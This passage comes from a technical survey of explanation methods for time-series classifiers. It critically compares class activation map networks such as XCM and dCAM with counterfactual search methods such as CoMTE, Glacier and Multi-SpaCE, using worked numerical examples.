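This is weak evidence that XCM's maps are better. Twenty series is a very small sample, and Fauvel and colleagues plotted only one of them. They also used only one threshold to decide which cells counted as highlighted, and another might have changed the gap. The two networks differ in more than their strides, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding upsampling.

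XCM's map also gave high scores to a feature that carried no information about the class. This could be because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, even though the later layers can treat the features differently. A feature that those layers don't use can then look as important as one they do. The same can happen in MTEX-CNN. Networks of this kind should therefore replace plain Grad-CAM for the feature map with a method that weights each cell separately, such as HiResCAM.

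Fauvel and colleagues also used XCM to detect when cows were fertile, from tables of only 4 days by 7 variables. In their example, the map highlighted a single entry, over-activity on the final day, which shows that a CAM can point to one entry. The limits calculated earlier for the 48 × 10 network come from its strides and wide filters, which a designer can change.

The result is also plausible, because restlessness is a familiar sign that a cow is in heat. But the map might highlight that entry only because its value was unusually large, so the explanation needs confirming. The first check is the filter length, because if the filters span three days, the cell for the final day also depends on the day before. The second is to replace the over-activity reading with an ordinary value and see whether the label changes. The table has only 28 entries, so replacing each one in turn would take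 just 28 more runs of the network and show whether any other entry has a similar effect. Repeating this for many cows would show whether the example was typical.

### A successor to XCM

*TSEM* (Pham, Kuestenmacher and Ploeger, 2022) replaces XCM's second branch with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the series one period at a time. The LSTM produces a weight for each period, and TSEM multiplies the first branch's map by these weights. Pham et al. argue that an LSTM can connect distant periods, while XCM's convolutional filters cover only short stretches of time.

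This brings back two of the problems that XCM was meant to solve. The LSTM's output has as many values as the chosen filter length, so the network has to stretch it to the length of the series. The LSTM also reads all the features, so a cell in the vibration row may be bright because of the temperature readings.

Pham and colleagues compared 11 models on 30 datasets. The average rank for accuracy was 3.5 for TSEM, 3.7 for XCM and 6.5 for MTEX-CNN, where lower is better. Some of the accuracy scores look unreliable. All 11 models scored 0.01 on a dataset of ten spoken digits, where random guessing would score about 0.1. XCM scored only 0.60 on a word-recognition dataset where Boniol and colleagues' ordinary convolutional network reached 0.99. XCM's low scores may therefore reflect how the models were trained more than how XCM is designed.

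They also compared the maps on a dataset of hand gestures with three features. XCM's maps scored better on Average Drop, while MTEX-CNN's scored better on the deletion and insertion tests. The area under the insertion curve was about 0.3 for the best MTEX-CNN maps and about 0.12 for XCM's. Trivial maps can score well on Average Drop, so the other two tests deserve more weight. But curves from different networks are hard to compare because the networks start with different levels of confidence, and one dataset isn't enough to show which design gives more faithful maps.

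### dCAM: shuffling the features

Boniol and colleagues take a different approach. Their filters compare all the features from the first layer on, and dCAM works out afterwards which feature mattered by changing the order of the rows. For a table with *D* features, the method has six steps:

1. Make *D* copies of the table, shifting the features by one place each time, so that every feature occupies every place once. For temperature (T), vibration (V) and pressure (P), the copies are TVP, VPT and PTV.
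2. Train a network on these stacks of copies. Each first-layer filter spans all the features of one copy and slides along time, and the network processes the copies separately until the final pooling.
3. Compute an ordinary CAM. It has one row per copy, so a high value means that this order of features produced evidence for the class in that period.
4. Shuffle the features at random, make a new stack and compute another CAM, without retraining. Boniol and colleagues use 100 shuffles.
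5. For each feature *d* and place *p*, average the CAM rows of all the copies in which *d* was in place *p*. Call the result $\bar{M}_{d,p}(t)$, where *t* is the period.
6. Compute the score of each entry:

$$\mathrm{dCAM}_d(t) = \mathrm{Var}_p\big(\bar{M}_{d,p}(t)\big)\cdot \mu(t)$$

Here μ(*t*) is the average of $\bar{M}_{d,p}(t)$ over all features and places, up to a constant factor. It acts like an ordinary CAM and identifies the periods that matter. The variance identifies the features that matter, since a feature's variance is zero if moving it to another place does not change the CAM.

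For example, suppose that in one period the CAM is 9 whenever vibration is in the second place and 3 otherwise. Averaging over all six possible orders gives these values:

| Feature | First place | Second place | Third place | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Vibration | 3 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 40 |
| Pressure | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

Vibration gets the highest score, but the other two features' scores aren't zero. When temperature is in the second place, vibration can't be there, so moving temperature also affects the CAM. In a case like this with $D$ features, the important feature's score is $(D-1)^2$ times that of each of the others, or 4 times for three features and 81 times for ten.

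With two features, the ratio is 1. There are only two possible orders, so both features get the same pair of values and the same variance, whatever the network has learned. dCAM therefore can't separate the pump's temperature from its vibration. For a similar reason, one stack of copies is never enough. Every feature takes the same set of CAM values as it moves through the places in the stack, and differences between features appear only after averaging over several shuffles.

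dCAM does nothing about blurring along the time axis. The residual network that Boniol and colleagues used has three blocks, each with filters of lengths 8, 5 and 3, so every cell can depend on 40 periods.

### How well dCAM finds the right entries

Boniol and colleagues planted patterns in artificial series to make two kinds of test. In the presence test, one class has patterns in two randomly chosen features at random times, and the other class has none. In the coincidence test, both classes have patterns, but two of them occur at the same time in only one class. A network has to compare features to pass the coincidence test.

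The table below gives the area under the precision–recall curve for series built from recordings of stars' brightness. The CAM, cCAM (the cCNN's map) and dCAM columns are for residual networks.

| Test | Features | CAM | MTEX-CNN | cCAM | dCAM | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 10 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Presence | 100 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Coincidence | 10 | 0.026 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.021 |
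| Coincidence | 40 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The simple cCAM was far better than dCAM when single features were enough to identify the class. It did no better than chance in the coincidence test, where its network's accuracy was also close to 50%. With ten features, only dCAM worked reasonably well in both tests. With 40 features, its network's accuracy in the coincidence test fell to 58%, and a map can only locate evidence that the network uses.

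A score of 0.43 is about 20 times better than chance, but many entries are still wrong. The network may have used only part of each planted pattern, but that probably doesn't explain all the errors, since cCAM scored 0.92 with the same patterns in the presence test. dCAM scored higher on series built from a second dataset, with 0.70 in the presence test and 0.50 in the coincidence test for ten features. In Serramazza and colleagues' later tests, its precision was at most 0.50.

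These results suggest choosing between the cCNN's map and dCAM by training a cCNN and an ordinary network on the same data and comparing their accuracy. If the cCNN is about as accurate, the classes probably don't depend on combinations of features, and its map is the better choice. If it is clearly less accurate, dCAM is worth the extra computation.

### Accuracy and running cost

Designing the network for dCAM doesn't seem to reduce its accuracy. On the 23 public datasets, the residual network with shuffled copies had an average accuracy of 0.793, compared with 0.766 for the ordinary one. More than half of this gain came from a single dataset, where accuracy rose from 0.66 to 1.00, so the result is better evidence that accuracy didn't fall than that it improved. For InceptionTime, another standard architecture, average accuracy fell slightly, from 0.735 to 0.723.

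The copies take up a lot of memory. The 48 × 10 example grows from 480 values to 4,800, and a table of 800 periods by 120 features from 96,000 to 11.5 million. Each training pass through the data takes longer, but Boniol and colleagues needed fewer passes, so the total time was similar. Each explanation takes 100 runs of the network, and tables with more features need more shuffles to get close to the best score.

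If the network misclassifies many of the shuffled tables, its dCAM is probably wrong. But some maps were poor even when the network classified nearly every order correctly. If the true class is unknown, the user could instead count how often the shuffled tables get the same label as the original.

*dCNN/dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) notes that the method is unsuitable when the order of the features carries the information. If two classes contain the same readings but from different sensors, the shifted copies can be indistinguishable to the network. This could matter for a row of identical sensors along a pipe, where the position of a leak determines which sensor reacts.

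One way to reduce computation is to remove uninformative features before training. *CAFO* (Kim, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that ranks whole features. The network turns each feature's series into an image that shows which periods have similar values, and processes each image with its own filters. An attention score between 0 and 1 then determines how strongly each feature's image affects the rest of the network. An extra term in the training loss pushes these scores apart to make the ranking clearer.

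In a test with sensors in a smart shoe, a classifier using all 14 features identified the wearer's activity with 95% accuracy. It reached 94% when retrained on the three highest-ranked features and 71% when retrained on the three lowest-ranked. The comparison with the lowest-ranked features shows that the choice of features matters, which makes this stronger evidence than *MTEX-CNN*'s retraining check. But CAFO doesn't identify periods, so it can only narrow the search to certain features.

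### A test on real pumps

The most detailed use of dCAM comes from French nuclear power plants, where Boniol and colleagues looked for early signs of unwanted vibration in feed-water pumps. They collected 444 series from 120 sensors around vibration events and 444 from periods without vibration. Each series lasts 80 minutes, with a reading every six seconds. They matched the two groups by operating power and year so that the network couldn't use either to identify the class. The best accuracy on held-out series over ten random splits was 89%.

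Nine of the 120 sensors stood out when their scores were averaged over all the vibration events. These sensors measure conditions such as the temperatures inside the pumps and the pressure and flow of the water leaving them. Their scores began to rise about ten minutes before the vibration. An ordinary CAM could not have singled out these sensors. The plant's experts found the result consistent with how the system works, and some of the highlighted temperature changes led them to investigate individual events.

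However, each series continues for five minutes after the vibration starts, and most of the highlighted stretches occurred during the vibration. The network may therefore have recognised the effects of the vibration, or the accompanying change in water flow, more than any early sign. Retraining it on series that end before the vibration starts would show whether the sensors give early warning.

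## Computing a counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual search works with an existing classifier, whereas the networks in the previous section have to be trained from scratch. The search changes entries in the table until the classifier gives a different label, and the list of changes is the explanation.

### The problem and the usual objective

Write *x* for the original table, *x′* for the changed one and *d*(*x*, *x′*) for the size of the change. A counterfactual explanation solves

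$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that the classifier puts } x' \text{ in class } c'$$

where *c′* is the target class. With two classes, the target is simply the other one. With more, the usual choice is the class with the second-highest probability, as Li, Bahri and colleagues explain in *Info-CELS* (2024). But an engineer who wants to know why a pump wasn't labelled "normal" should make "normal" the target, even if another kind of fault came second.

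A label changes abruptly, so it gives the search no direction until the change has already happened. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, therefore use the classifier's score, which changes gradually:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here *f*(*x′*) is the score of the changed table and *y′* is the score the user wants. The first term is large when *f*(*x′*) is far from *y′*, and the second grows as the changed table differs more from the original. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

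The search works as follows:

1. Choose the wanted score and the distance, and start with a small λ.
2. Fill *x′* with random starting values.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every entry of *x′*, move each entry a little in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeat until it stops falling.
4. If the score is still too far from *y′*, increase λ and return to step 3.
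5. Repeat the search from other random starts and keep the best result.

The search uses the same procedure as training a network, except that it adjusts the data instead of the weights. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm, and found that any algorithm able to train the classifier worked about equally well. The random starts are necessary because a search can get stuck at a table that no small step improves, even when a much closer counterfactual exists. The different results can also serve as alternative explanations.

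### Why a change to one entry can still be ambiguous

The search adjusts the entries directly, so it needs no upsampling. Its answer may not be unique, because the filters determine how the score responds to each entry, and the score may respond in the same way to several of them. In the pump example, the "fault" score has to fall from 6 to 4. Lowering the vibration in period 4 by 1 mm/s reduces the score by 4/9, and no other entry has a larger effect per unit. The smallest total change is therefore 4.5, which lowers the vibration in period 4 from 6 to 1.5 mm/s.

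But period 2 also falls under two filter positions, so lowering its vibration from 0 to −4.5 has the same effect. The two answers are equally good by this distance, so a program may return either, or a mixture of both, even though nothing unusual happened in period 2. A rule that no reading may fall below the normal level would exclude the change to period 2, but the user has to supply the rule.

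Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, treat such ties as part of the explanation. In their example, an input has three values, each 0 or 1. Its class is 1 if the first two values are both 1 or if the third is 1. The input (1, 0, 0) has class 0, and changing either the second or the third value gives class 1, so the full explanation includes both changes as alternatives.

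Listing every nearest counterfactual can take too long for a larger input, so Ignatiev and colleagues also compute explanations that consist of one set of changes and the values that must stay the same for those changes to work. In the example, changing the third value works whatever the other two are, but changing the second works only if the first stays at 1. A single changed input wouldn't show whether a change depends on the other values.

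### How the distance decides which entries change

A counterfactual can be computed by hand for a classifier whose input has four entries. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the entries, with weights 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The current score is 1.2, and the label changes when the score reaches zero. The table shows how far each entry has to fall under three definitions of the smallest change.

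| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Smallest sum of squared changes | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Smallest sum of absolute changes | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with no change above 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| or | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All of these reduce the score by exactly 1.2. In the last two rows, for example, the reduction is 0.8 + 0.4. They stop at a score of zero because any further change would be unnecessary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) uses the same fact, that the nearest counterfactual for a linear classifier lies on the boundary between the classes.

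Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones with the same total, so the best solution spreads the change over every entry in proportion to its weight. With absolute changes, each unit of change adds the same penalty in any entry, so the whole change would go to the entry with the largest weight, but the limit of 1 makes a second entry necessary. Entries 2 and 3 are equally good choices. Splitting the remaining change between them gives the same total but alters three entries instead of two.

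So the same classifier and input can give an explanation that names one, two or four entries, depending on the distance and the limits. Someone who reports that "a single reading decided the label" should also say which distance they used.

The objective with λ behaves slightly differently from the exact solution. With absolute changes and a wanted score of zero, these are the best answers for several values of λ:

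| λ | Fall in entry 1 | Remaining score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 0.006 |

The other three entries stay unchanged throughout. An entry moves only when the benefit of moving it by one unit is at least as large as the penalty. When the two are equal for entry 1, the benefit for entries 2 and 3 is only half the penalty. If λ is small, entry 1 stays unchanged too.

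The remaining score never reaches zero, so none of these four answers changes the label. Aiming slightly past the boundary is a simple fix. With a wanted score of −0.1 and λ = 10, entry 1 falls by 1.55 and the score becomes −0.04. Wachter and colleagues' results also miss their target slightly. They asked what would give patients a diabetes risk score of 0.5, and the counterfactuals they report have scores of 0.51.

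For simple classifiers, a solver can find the exact answer without λ. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) calls stability a major concern with the λ approach, and shows that a linear classifier and a weighted sum of absolute changes give a linear programme, which can be solved quickly and exactly. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) notes that many other standard classifiers, though not deep networks in general, lead to convex problems, which are also efficient to solve. With a deep network, the search is approximate, and the absolute distance only encourages sparsity. Adam rarely stops exactly at an entry's original value, so the result may contain hundreds of tiny changes. The user can set these to zero, but should then rerun the classifier to confirm that the label still changes.

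### Putting different features on one scale

The four-entry example treats a one-unit change in any entry as equally large. If a one-unit change in entry 1 counted three times as much as one in any other entry, the smallest counterfactual change would lower entry 2 or entry 3 by 3 and leave entry 1 unchanged.

Wachter and colleagues tested the effect of the distance on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. They asked what would give each student an average predicted grade. One student had a GPA of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and a better-than-average prediction. With race restricted to valid values, three distances gave these counterfactuals:

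| Distance | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, no scaling | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

GPAs differ by a few points and exam scores by tens of points, so without scaling, the search treats a large change in GPA as a small one and arrives at an impossible GPA. Scaling fixes this, and using the absolute distance also leaves the GPA unchanged.

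Wachter and colleagues recommend the last of the three as a first choice:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The MAD of a feature is the median distance of its values from their median. Unlike the standard deviation, it changes little when a few readings are extreme. But it can be 0 for a sensor that usually stays at one level. In the pump table, five of the six vibration readings are 0, so their MAD is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Setting a minimum value for MAD, or using the standard deviation instead, avoids this.

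No formula of this kind can determine a fair exchange between features. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, include among the easily overlooked assumptions the idea that training data alone can put features on a common scale. For example, a temperature sensor's readings may vary a lot because the weather does, but that variation is little indication of how hard it would be to cool the pump by one degree.

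A prediction may depend on an entry that the counterfactual does not change. In the student data, the final counterfactuals changed the race of both black students but not of the three white students, although the same network made all five predictions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes race shows the prediction depends on it, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

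### Choosing a method for time series

In a time series, neighbouring values usually depend on each other, so a search that treats them as separate numbers can produce an unrealistic series. In *What-If Explanations Over Time*, Schlegel and Seidl (2026) sort the many alternatives into six families. Their ratings of computational demand, given below, are based on published results and their own judgement, not on a single benchmark.

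| Family | What it needs | Cost | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Gradients, or estimates of them | Low | Small changes spread over many periods |
| Evolutionary search | Only the classifier's scores | High | Too slow for long series or quick answers |
| Real examples | Data from the target class | Medium | Poor results when no similar example exists |
| Latent spaces | A trained generative model | Medium to high | Changes that are hard to trace to single entries |
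| Segments | A way to find meaningful stretches | Medium | Failure when the label depends on an overall trend |
| Hybrids | The needs of the methods they combine | Medium to high | Results that depend on many settings |

According to Schlegel and Seidl, most of these methods change the label in nearly every benchmark case, so the success rate is rarely a reason to prefer one over another. The methods differ mainly in where they change the input and how realistic the result looks.

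**Optimisation** covers the search described above and its variants, such as CoMTE, which looks for a small set of features to change. It often makes the smallest total change, but in Schlegel and Seidl's tests, searches without extra constraints altered more than 70% of the time points, while evolutionary methods altered as few as 10%. In a series of 48 periods, that is about 34 periods against 5, and a counterfactual that changes 34 periods slightly does little to show which period mattered.

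Keeping the computation low also requires access to gradients. Without them, a program can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each entry slightly and running the classifier each time. For 480 entries, that takes 960 runs per step, or 96,000 for a search of 100 steps.

**Evolutionary search** doesn't use gradients. It starts with a population of changed tables, keeps the best, and makes new ones by altering them at random and combining parts of different tables. Methods such as TSEvo judge the candidates on several criteria at once and return every candidate that no other beats on all of them. In the four-entry example, suppose the criteria are the number of changed entries and the largest single change. The best answers are then one entry changed by 1.5, two by 1, three by 0.75 or four by 0.67, and the user can choose between fewer changes and smaller ones. The search is slow,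 with published running times ranging from minutes to hours per input.

Starting from a **real example** makes the counterfactual more realistic. Some methods start from the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar available series that the classifier puts in another class. Native Guide, which Delaney, Greene and Keane introduced in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2020), modifies the parts of this neighbour that matter most for the classification.

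A related method, CELS, blends the original series with its neighbour. It learns a number θ between 0 and 1 for each period and computes

$$x'_t = (1 - \theta_t)\, x_t + \theta_t\, n_t$$

where *n* is the neighbour. The training loss rewards a high probability for the target class, small values of θ, and similar values in neighbouring periods. CELS then rounds every θ to 0 or 1, which leaves more periods unchanged but sometimes restores the original label. Li, Bahri and colleagues removed the rounding, and the label then changed in every case they tested.

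Blending works badly if the same event happens at different times in the two series. If one has a spike in period 10 and the other in period 14, an equal blend has two half-height spikes and may resemble neither class. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness and notes that the blend can be implausible even when the label changes.

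**Segment methods** replace whole stretches of a series, often using shapelets, which are short patterns typical of one class. An engineer may find "the rise between 10:00 and 11:00" easier to understand than a list of separate readings. But these methods change every reading in the stretch, including any that did not affect the label. They may also find no counterfactual if the label depends on a pattern that spans the whole day, such as a slow rise in temperature.

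**Hybrids** combine these approaches. Time-CF, for example, uses shapelets and TimeGAN, a network that generates artificial series. In *Shapelet-based Model-agnostic Counterfactual Local Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it on several single-feature datasets.

### A latent-space method in steps

Latent-space methods search among compressed descriptions of series instead of changing the readings directly. They often use an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder turns a series into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list back into a series. Because the decoder was trained on real series, its output is more likely to resemble a real series.

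Wang, Samsten and colleagues (2024), in *Glacier*, describe a method of this kind for series with one feature and two classes:

1. Train an autoencoder on the training series, and encode the series *x* as a list of numbers *z*.
2. Give each period a weight *a*. A weight of 0 lets the period change freely, and a weight of 1 makes changes to it costly.
3. Decode *z* into a candidate series *x′*, and run the classifier on it to get the probability *p* of the target class.
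4. Compute the loss, where *T* is the number of periods:

$$L = w\,(p - \tau)^2 + (1 - w)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,|x'_t - x_t|$$

5. Use the gradient of the loss to adjust *z*, and return to step 3.
6. Stop when *p* is at least τ and no more than 0.001 above it, or after a set number of steps (100 by default). Decode the final *z*.

The loss has the same two parts as Wachter and colleagues' objective, but *w* stays fixed during the search instead of increasing. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, on 40 datasets, *w* and τ were both 0.5. At these values, the result lies just inside the target class, so a little noise in the readings could restore the old label. If the search reaches the step limit first, the program returns the latest series whether or not the label has changed.

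The decoder also makes it harder to see which periods mattered. An autoencoder rarely reproduces its input exactly, so the decoded series differs slightly from the original in every period, even before the search changes anything. Encoding and decoding the original series without a search shows how large these differences are, and only changes clearly larger than them can be attributed to the search. It also shows whether the autoencoder has smoothed away a spike that lasts one period, which might change the label by itself. Glacier can also run without an autoencoder, adjusting the readings directly.

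The weights in step 2 can be the same for all periods, the same for all series, or specific to one series. For the last option, the program divides the series into up to 11 stretches. It then makes 100 copies with random stretches replaced by a background signal and estimates how each stretch affects the probability of the target class. About a quarter of the stretches get a weight of 0.

The released code chooses which quarter to free from the penalty based on the target class. When the target is class 1, it frees the stretches that count most against that class, as one would expect. When the target is class 0, it frees the stretches that already count most in favour of that class. The freed stretches are therefore not reliable evidence of what the classifier relied on, and because changes there are not penalised, the location of the changes partly reflects this setting.

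A simplified version in tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.glacier* leaves out the autoencoder and accepts tables with several features. With weights specific to one series, it chooses the stretches from the first feature alone and gives every feature the same weights. It can therefore let period 20 change freely for all ten sensors, but not for the temperature sensor alone. Maps from one-dimensional networks have the same limitation. According to the source code, tree-based classifiers are poorly suited to this method because their probabilities change in jumps and often have no useful gradient.

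Newer methods address some of these problems. *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification* (Yamaguchi, Kaji and colleagues, 2026) presents CELT, which doesn't need gradients from the classifier. CELT arranges the latent space so that examples of the target class form clusters, then edits as few stretches of the series as possible. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder, which is designed to generate new examples, for time series with several features.

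Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues train a network, called the actor, that takes an encoded series and a target class and produces the encoded counterfactual in one step, so no new search is needed for each input. During training, the reward is 1 when the classifier assigns the decoded counterfactual to the target class and 0 otherwise. This reward has no useful gradient, so a second network learns a smooth estimate of it, and the actor is trained on that estimate. An extra penalty keeps the counterfactual close to the original series.

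Once trained, the actor can explain thousands of series quickly and needs only the classifier's predictions. But on 13 datasets, it changed the series more in total than methods that directly edit selected parts, so it is better suited to producing many realistic examples than to finding the one reading that mattered.

### Comparing methods with shared software

Schlegel and Seidl's software library, CFTS, includes methods from all six families. Each method takes a trained classifier and a dataset in the same format, so a user can run several on one input without rewriting anything. CFTS doesn't yet include learned policies like the actor.

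The library also computes the same measures for every result, including the total change, the number of changed points and the number of separate stretches they form. No single measure is enough, because two counterfactuals can have the same squared distance from the original even if one changes a single stretch and the other adds faint noise to the whole series.

To find the decisive entry, it makes sense to start with a search that uses an absolute distance and realistic limits on each feature, then run a method with a different typical fault, such as an evolutionary search. If both change the same feature in the same periods, the result is less likely to come from the search method. If they disagree, both counterfactuals may still be valid, and the input may contain several entries that could have changed the classifier's decision.

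## Limiting the changes to a few features and periods

A counterfactual that changes half of a table may be valid, but it does little to help someone looking for one decisive reading. Most methods that aim for fewer changes copy values from a real example, usually the nearest unlike neighbour. The smallest piece a method can change varies, and it limits how specific the explanation can be, much as the size of a map cell does for a CAM.

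| Method | Smallest possible change | What it can name |
|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | One whole feature | A feature, but no period |
| AB-CF | All features over a fixed window | Periods, but no feature |
| Native Guide | A stretch of a single-feature series | Periods |
| SETS | A stretch that matches a typical pattern | A stretch of time |
| TSEvo, Multi-SpaCE, M-CELS, CONFETTI | One entry | A feature and a period |

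The unit is only a lower limit. A method that can change single entries may still change hundreds of them.

### Swapping whole features

Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, introduced CoMTE to explain classifiers that monitor supercomputers. One of their datasets has 839 features, such as memory use and network traffic. The search has four steps:

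1. Find the training examples most similar to the original table among those that the classifier correctly puts in the target class.
2. Take one of these examples and try swapping each of its features into the original table. Keep the swap that raises the probability of the target class most.
3. Repeat with the remaining features until the probability reaches 0.95.
4. Do the same with the other examples, and return the best result.

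For a table with ten features, each example takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 runs of the classifier. This becomes slow with hundreds of features, so Ates and colleagues also offer a faster search. It starts from a random set of features, tries random changes to the set, and then drops any feature that doesn't affect the probability.

Neither search is certain to find the smallest set. Suppose the classifier is a vote of six decision trees, so a probability of 0.95 requires all six to agree. Swapping feature A changes the votes of trees 1 to 4, swapping B changes trees 1, 2 and 5, and swapping C changes trees 3, 4 and 6. The step-by-step search picks A first and then needs both B and C, although B and C would have been enough. Ates and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. The faster search also doesn't favor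 one feature over two or three, because by default its objective penalizes only features beyond the third.

Most of CoMTE's explanations contained fewer than three features, though a few hard cases needed up to ten. For a program with a memory leak, swapping two features was enough to change the label to "healthy". One was the rate at which the program requested memory. Its plot shows repeated bursts of requests, but CoMTE replaced the feature in every period, so the counterfactual doesn't show whether replacing one burst would have been enough.

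In another case, the classifier had missed a network fault, and six features had to change together before it labelled it a fault. Some of the six count the same traffic in different units. Changing one count without the other did not change the label, because the classifier had learned that the two move together. A search for a single decisive feature would correctly find none.

Ates and colleagues also tested CoMTE on simple classifiers that used only five to nine known features, and CoMTE swapped only features that the classifier used. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because swapping an unused feature doesn't change the probability, so the search would be unlikely to keep it.

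### Swapping stretches of time

Native Guide works on series with a single feature, so it only has to choose which period to change. It uses a CAM to find the most important short period and replaces the values there with those of the nearest unlike neighbour. If the label stays the same, it lengthens the period and repeats the replacement. In the worst case, the period covers the whole series and the result is the neighbour itself, so the search always ends with a different label.

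Delaney and colleagues deliberately change one unbroken stretch of the series. Earlier work on data without a time axis recommended changing at most two features, but they argue that this rule doesn't suit time series, because a single reading may mean as little to a person as a single pixel. Changing one stretch makes sense for a heartbeat, where the shape of the curve matters, but is less suitable for a sensor fault that lasts one reading, or for two separate events. If the label depends on spikes in periods 5 and 40, a single stretch has to replace all 36 periods from 5 to 40.

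Refoyo and Luengo (2025), in *Multi-SpaCE*, measured the effect of this rule on 15 single-feature datasets. Native Guide changed between 22% and 71% of the periods, depending on the dataset. Multi-SpaCE, which allows several stretches, changed between 1% and 26%. On the GunPoint dataset of hand movements, Native Guide changed an average of about 35 of the 150 periods, and Multi-SpaCE changed about 21. Both methods changed the label every time.

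AB-CF extends the idea to several features by copying all of them at once. It divides the series into fixed-length windows, ranks them by an entropy measure computed from the classifier's output, and copies the top-ranked windows from the neighbour until the label changes. Li, Bahri and colleagues (2024) point out in *M-CELS* that this assumes the important parts of every feature occur at the same time. If a single temperature reading decides the label in the 48 × 10 example, copying a window of five periods changes 49 other entries unnecessarily. In Refoyo and Luengo's tests on ten datasets with several features, AB-CF also often failed to change the label, succeeding in 22% to 77% of cases.

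SETS finds where shapelets occur in the original series and replaces those stretches with the neighbour's values. Its precision in time depends on the length of the shapelets, which the user limits in advance.

### Choosing single entries

TSEvo, the evolutionary method from the previous section, can change any entry. Its criteria are the size of the change, the number of changes and their plausibility. It has to search for both the entries to change and their new values, so the number of possibilities is very large.

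**Multi-SpaCE** simplifies the search by taking every new value from the nearest unlike neighbour. It only has to find a mask, a table of ones and zeros in which a one means "copy this entry". With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. Make 100 random masks that each select 20% of the periods and apply to all features at once.
2. Over 75 rounds, combine the masks and lengthen or shorten their stretches. If no mask has changed the label after 50 rounds, start again with masks that select more periods.
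3. Over another 25 rounds, treat each feature separately and remove whole stretches at random.
4. Return every mask that no other beats on all four criteria, which are the probability of the target class, the share of entries changed, the number of separate stretches and the plausibility of the result.

A mask that fails to change the label receives a large penalty on every criterion, so it always ranks below one that succeeds. Refoyo and Luengo report that the label changed for every input they tested.

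The third step determines how precise the answer is, because it keeps or removes whole stretches from each feature without trimming them. The stretches that remain therefore usually begin and end where the shared mask put them. On BasicMotions, which has smartwatch data in tables of 100 periods by 6 features, Multi-SpaCE changed about 120 entries in four or five stretches, an average of about 27 periods per stretch. On RacketSports, with 30 periods and 6 features, it changed about 22 entries in three stretches. These figures are averages from a setting that gives more weight to few stretches than to few changes. A user who wants fewer changes can choose a different mask from the returned set.

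Limiting the changes can make a counterfactual less realistic. In an example with recorded speech movements, the most plausible counterfactuals changed all features in the same periods, and plausibility fell as the changes became fewer and more scattered. The likely reason, as with Ates and colleagues' six network features, is that sensors that normally move together look wrong when only one of them changes.

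**M-CELS** replaces the yes-or-no mask with a number θ between 0 and 1 for each entry. As in CELS, the single-feature version from the previous section, θ sets how far the entry moves towards the neighbour's value. For a table with *D* features and *T* periods, the method uses gradients to minimise

$$L = \lambda\big(1 - P(c' \mid x')\big) + \frac{1}{DT}\sum_{d,t}\theta_{d,t} + \frac{1}{DT}\sum_{d}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(\theta_{d,t}-\theta_{d,t+1}\big)^2$$

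where *P* is the probability of the target class *c′*. The second term keeps the changes small and the third keeps them smooth over time.

These terms only weakly discourage changing more than one entry. In the 48 × 10 example, copying one entry completely adds 1/480 to the second term and 2/480 to the third, because θ rises at the entry and falls after it. Also copying the next period adds only another 1/480, or about 0.002. Li and colleagues set λ to 1, so copying the extra entry lowers the loss whenever it raises the probability by more than 0.002, even if the label has already changed.

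As its last step, M-CELS sets every θ of 0.5 or less to zero. Like the rounding in CELS, this cut-off can bring back the original label. *Info-CELS* compares results with and without such a cut-off on two datasets with several features. On BasicMotions, the label changed every time with either method. On Cricket, which records umpires' hand signals, it changed in 94% of cases with the cut-off and 100% without it. But without a cut-off, almost every entry may change a little. A reasonable compromise is to apply the cut-off, rerun the classifier and, if the original label has returned, restore the dropped changes in order of θ until the label changes again.

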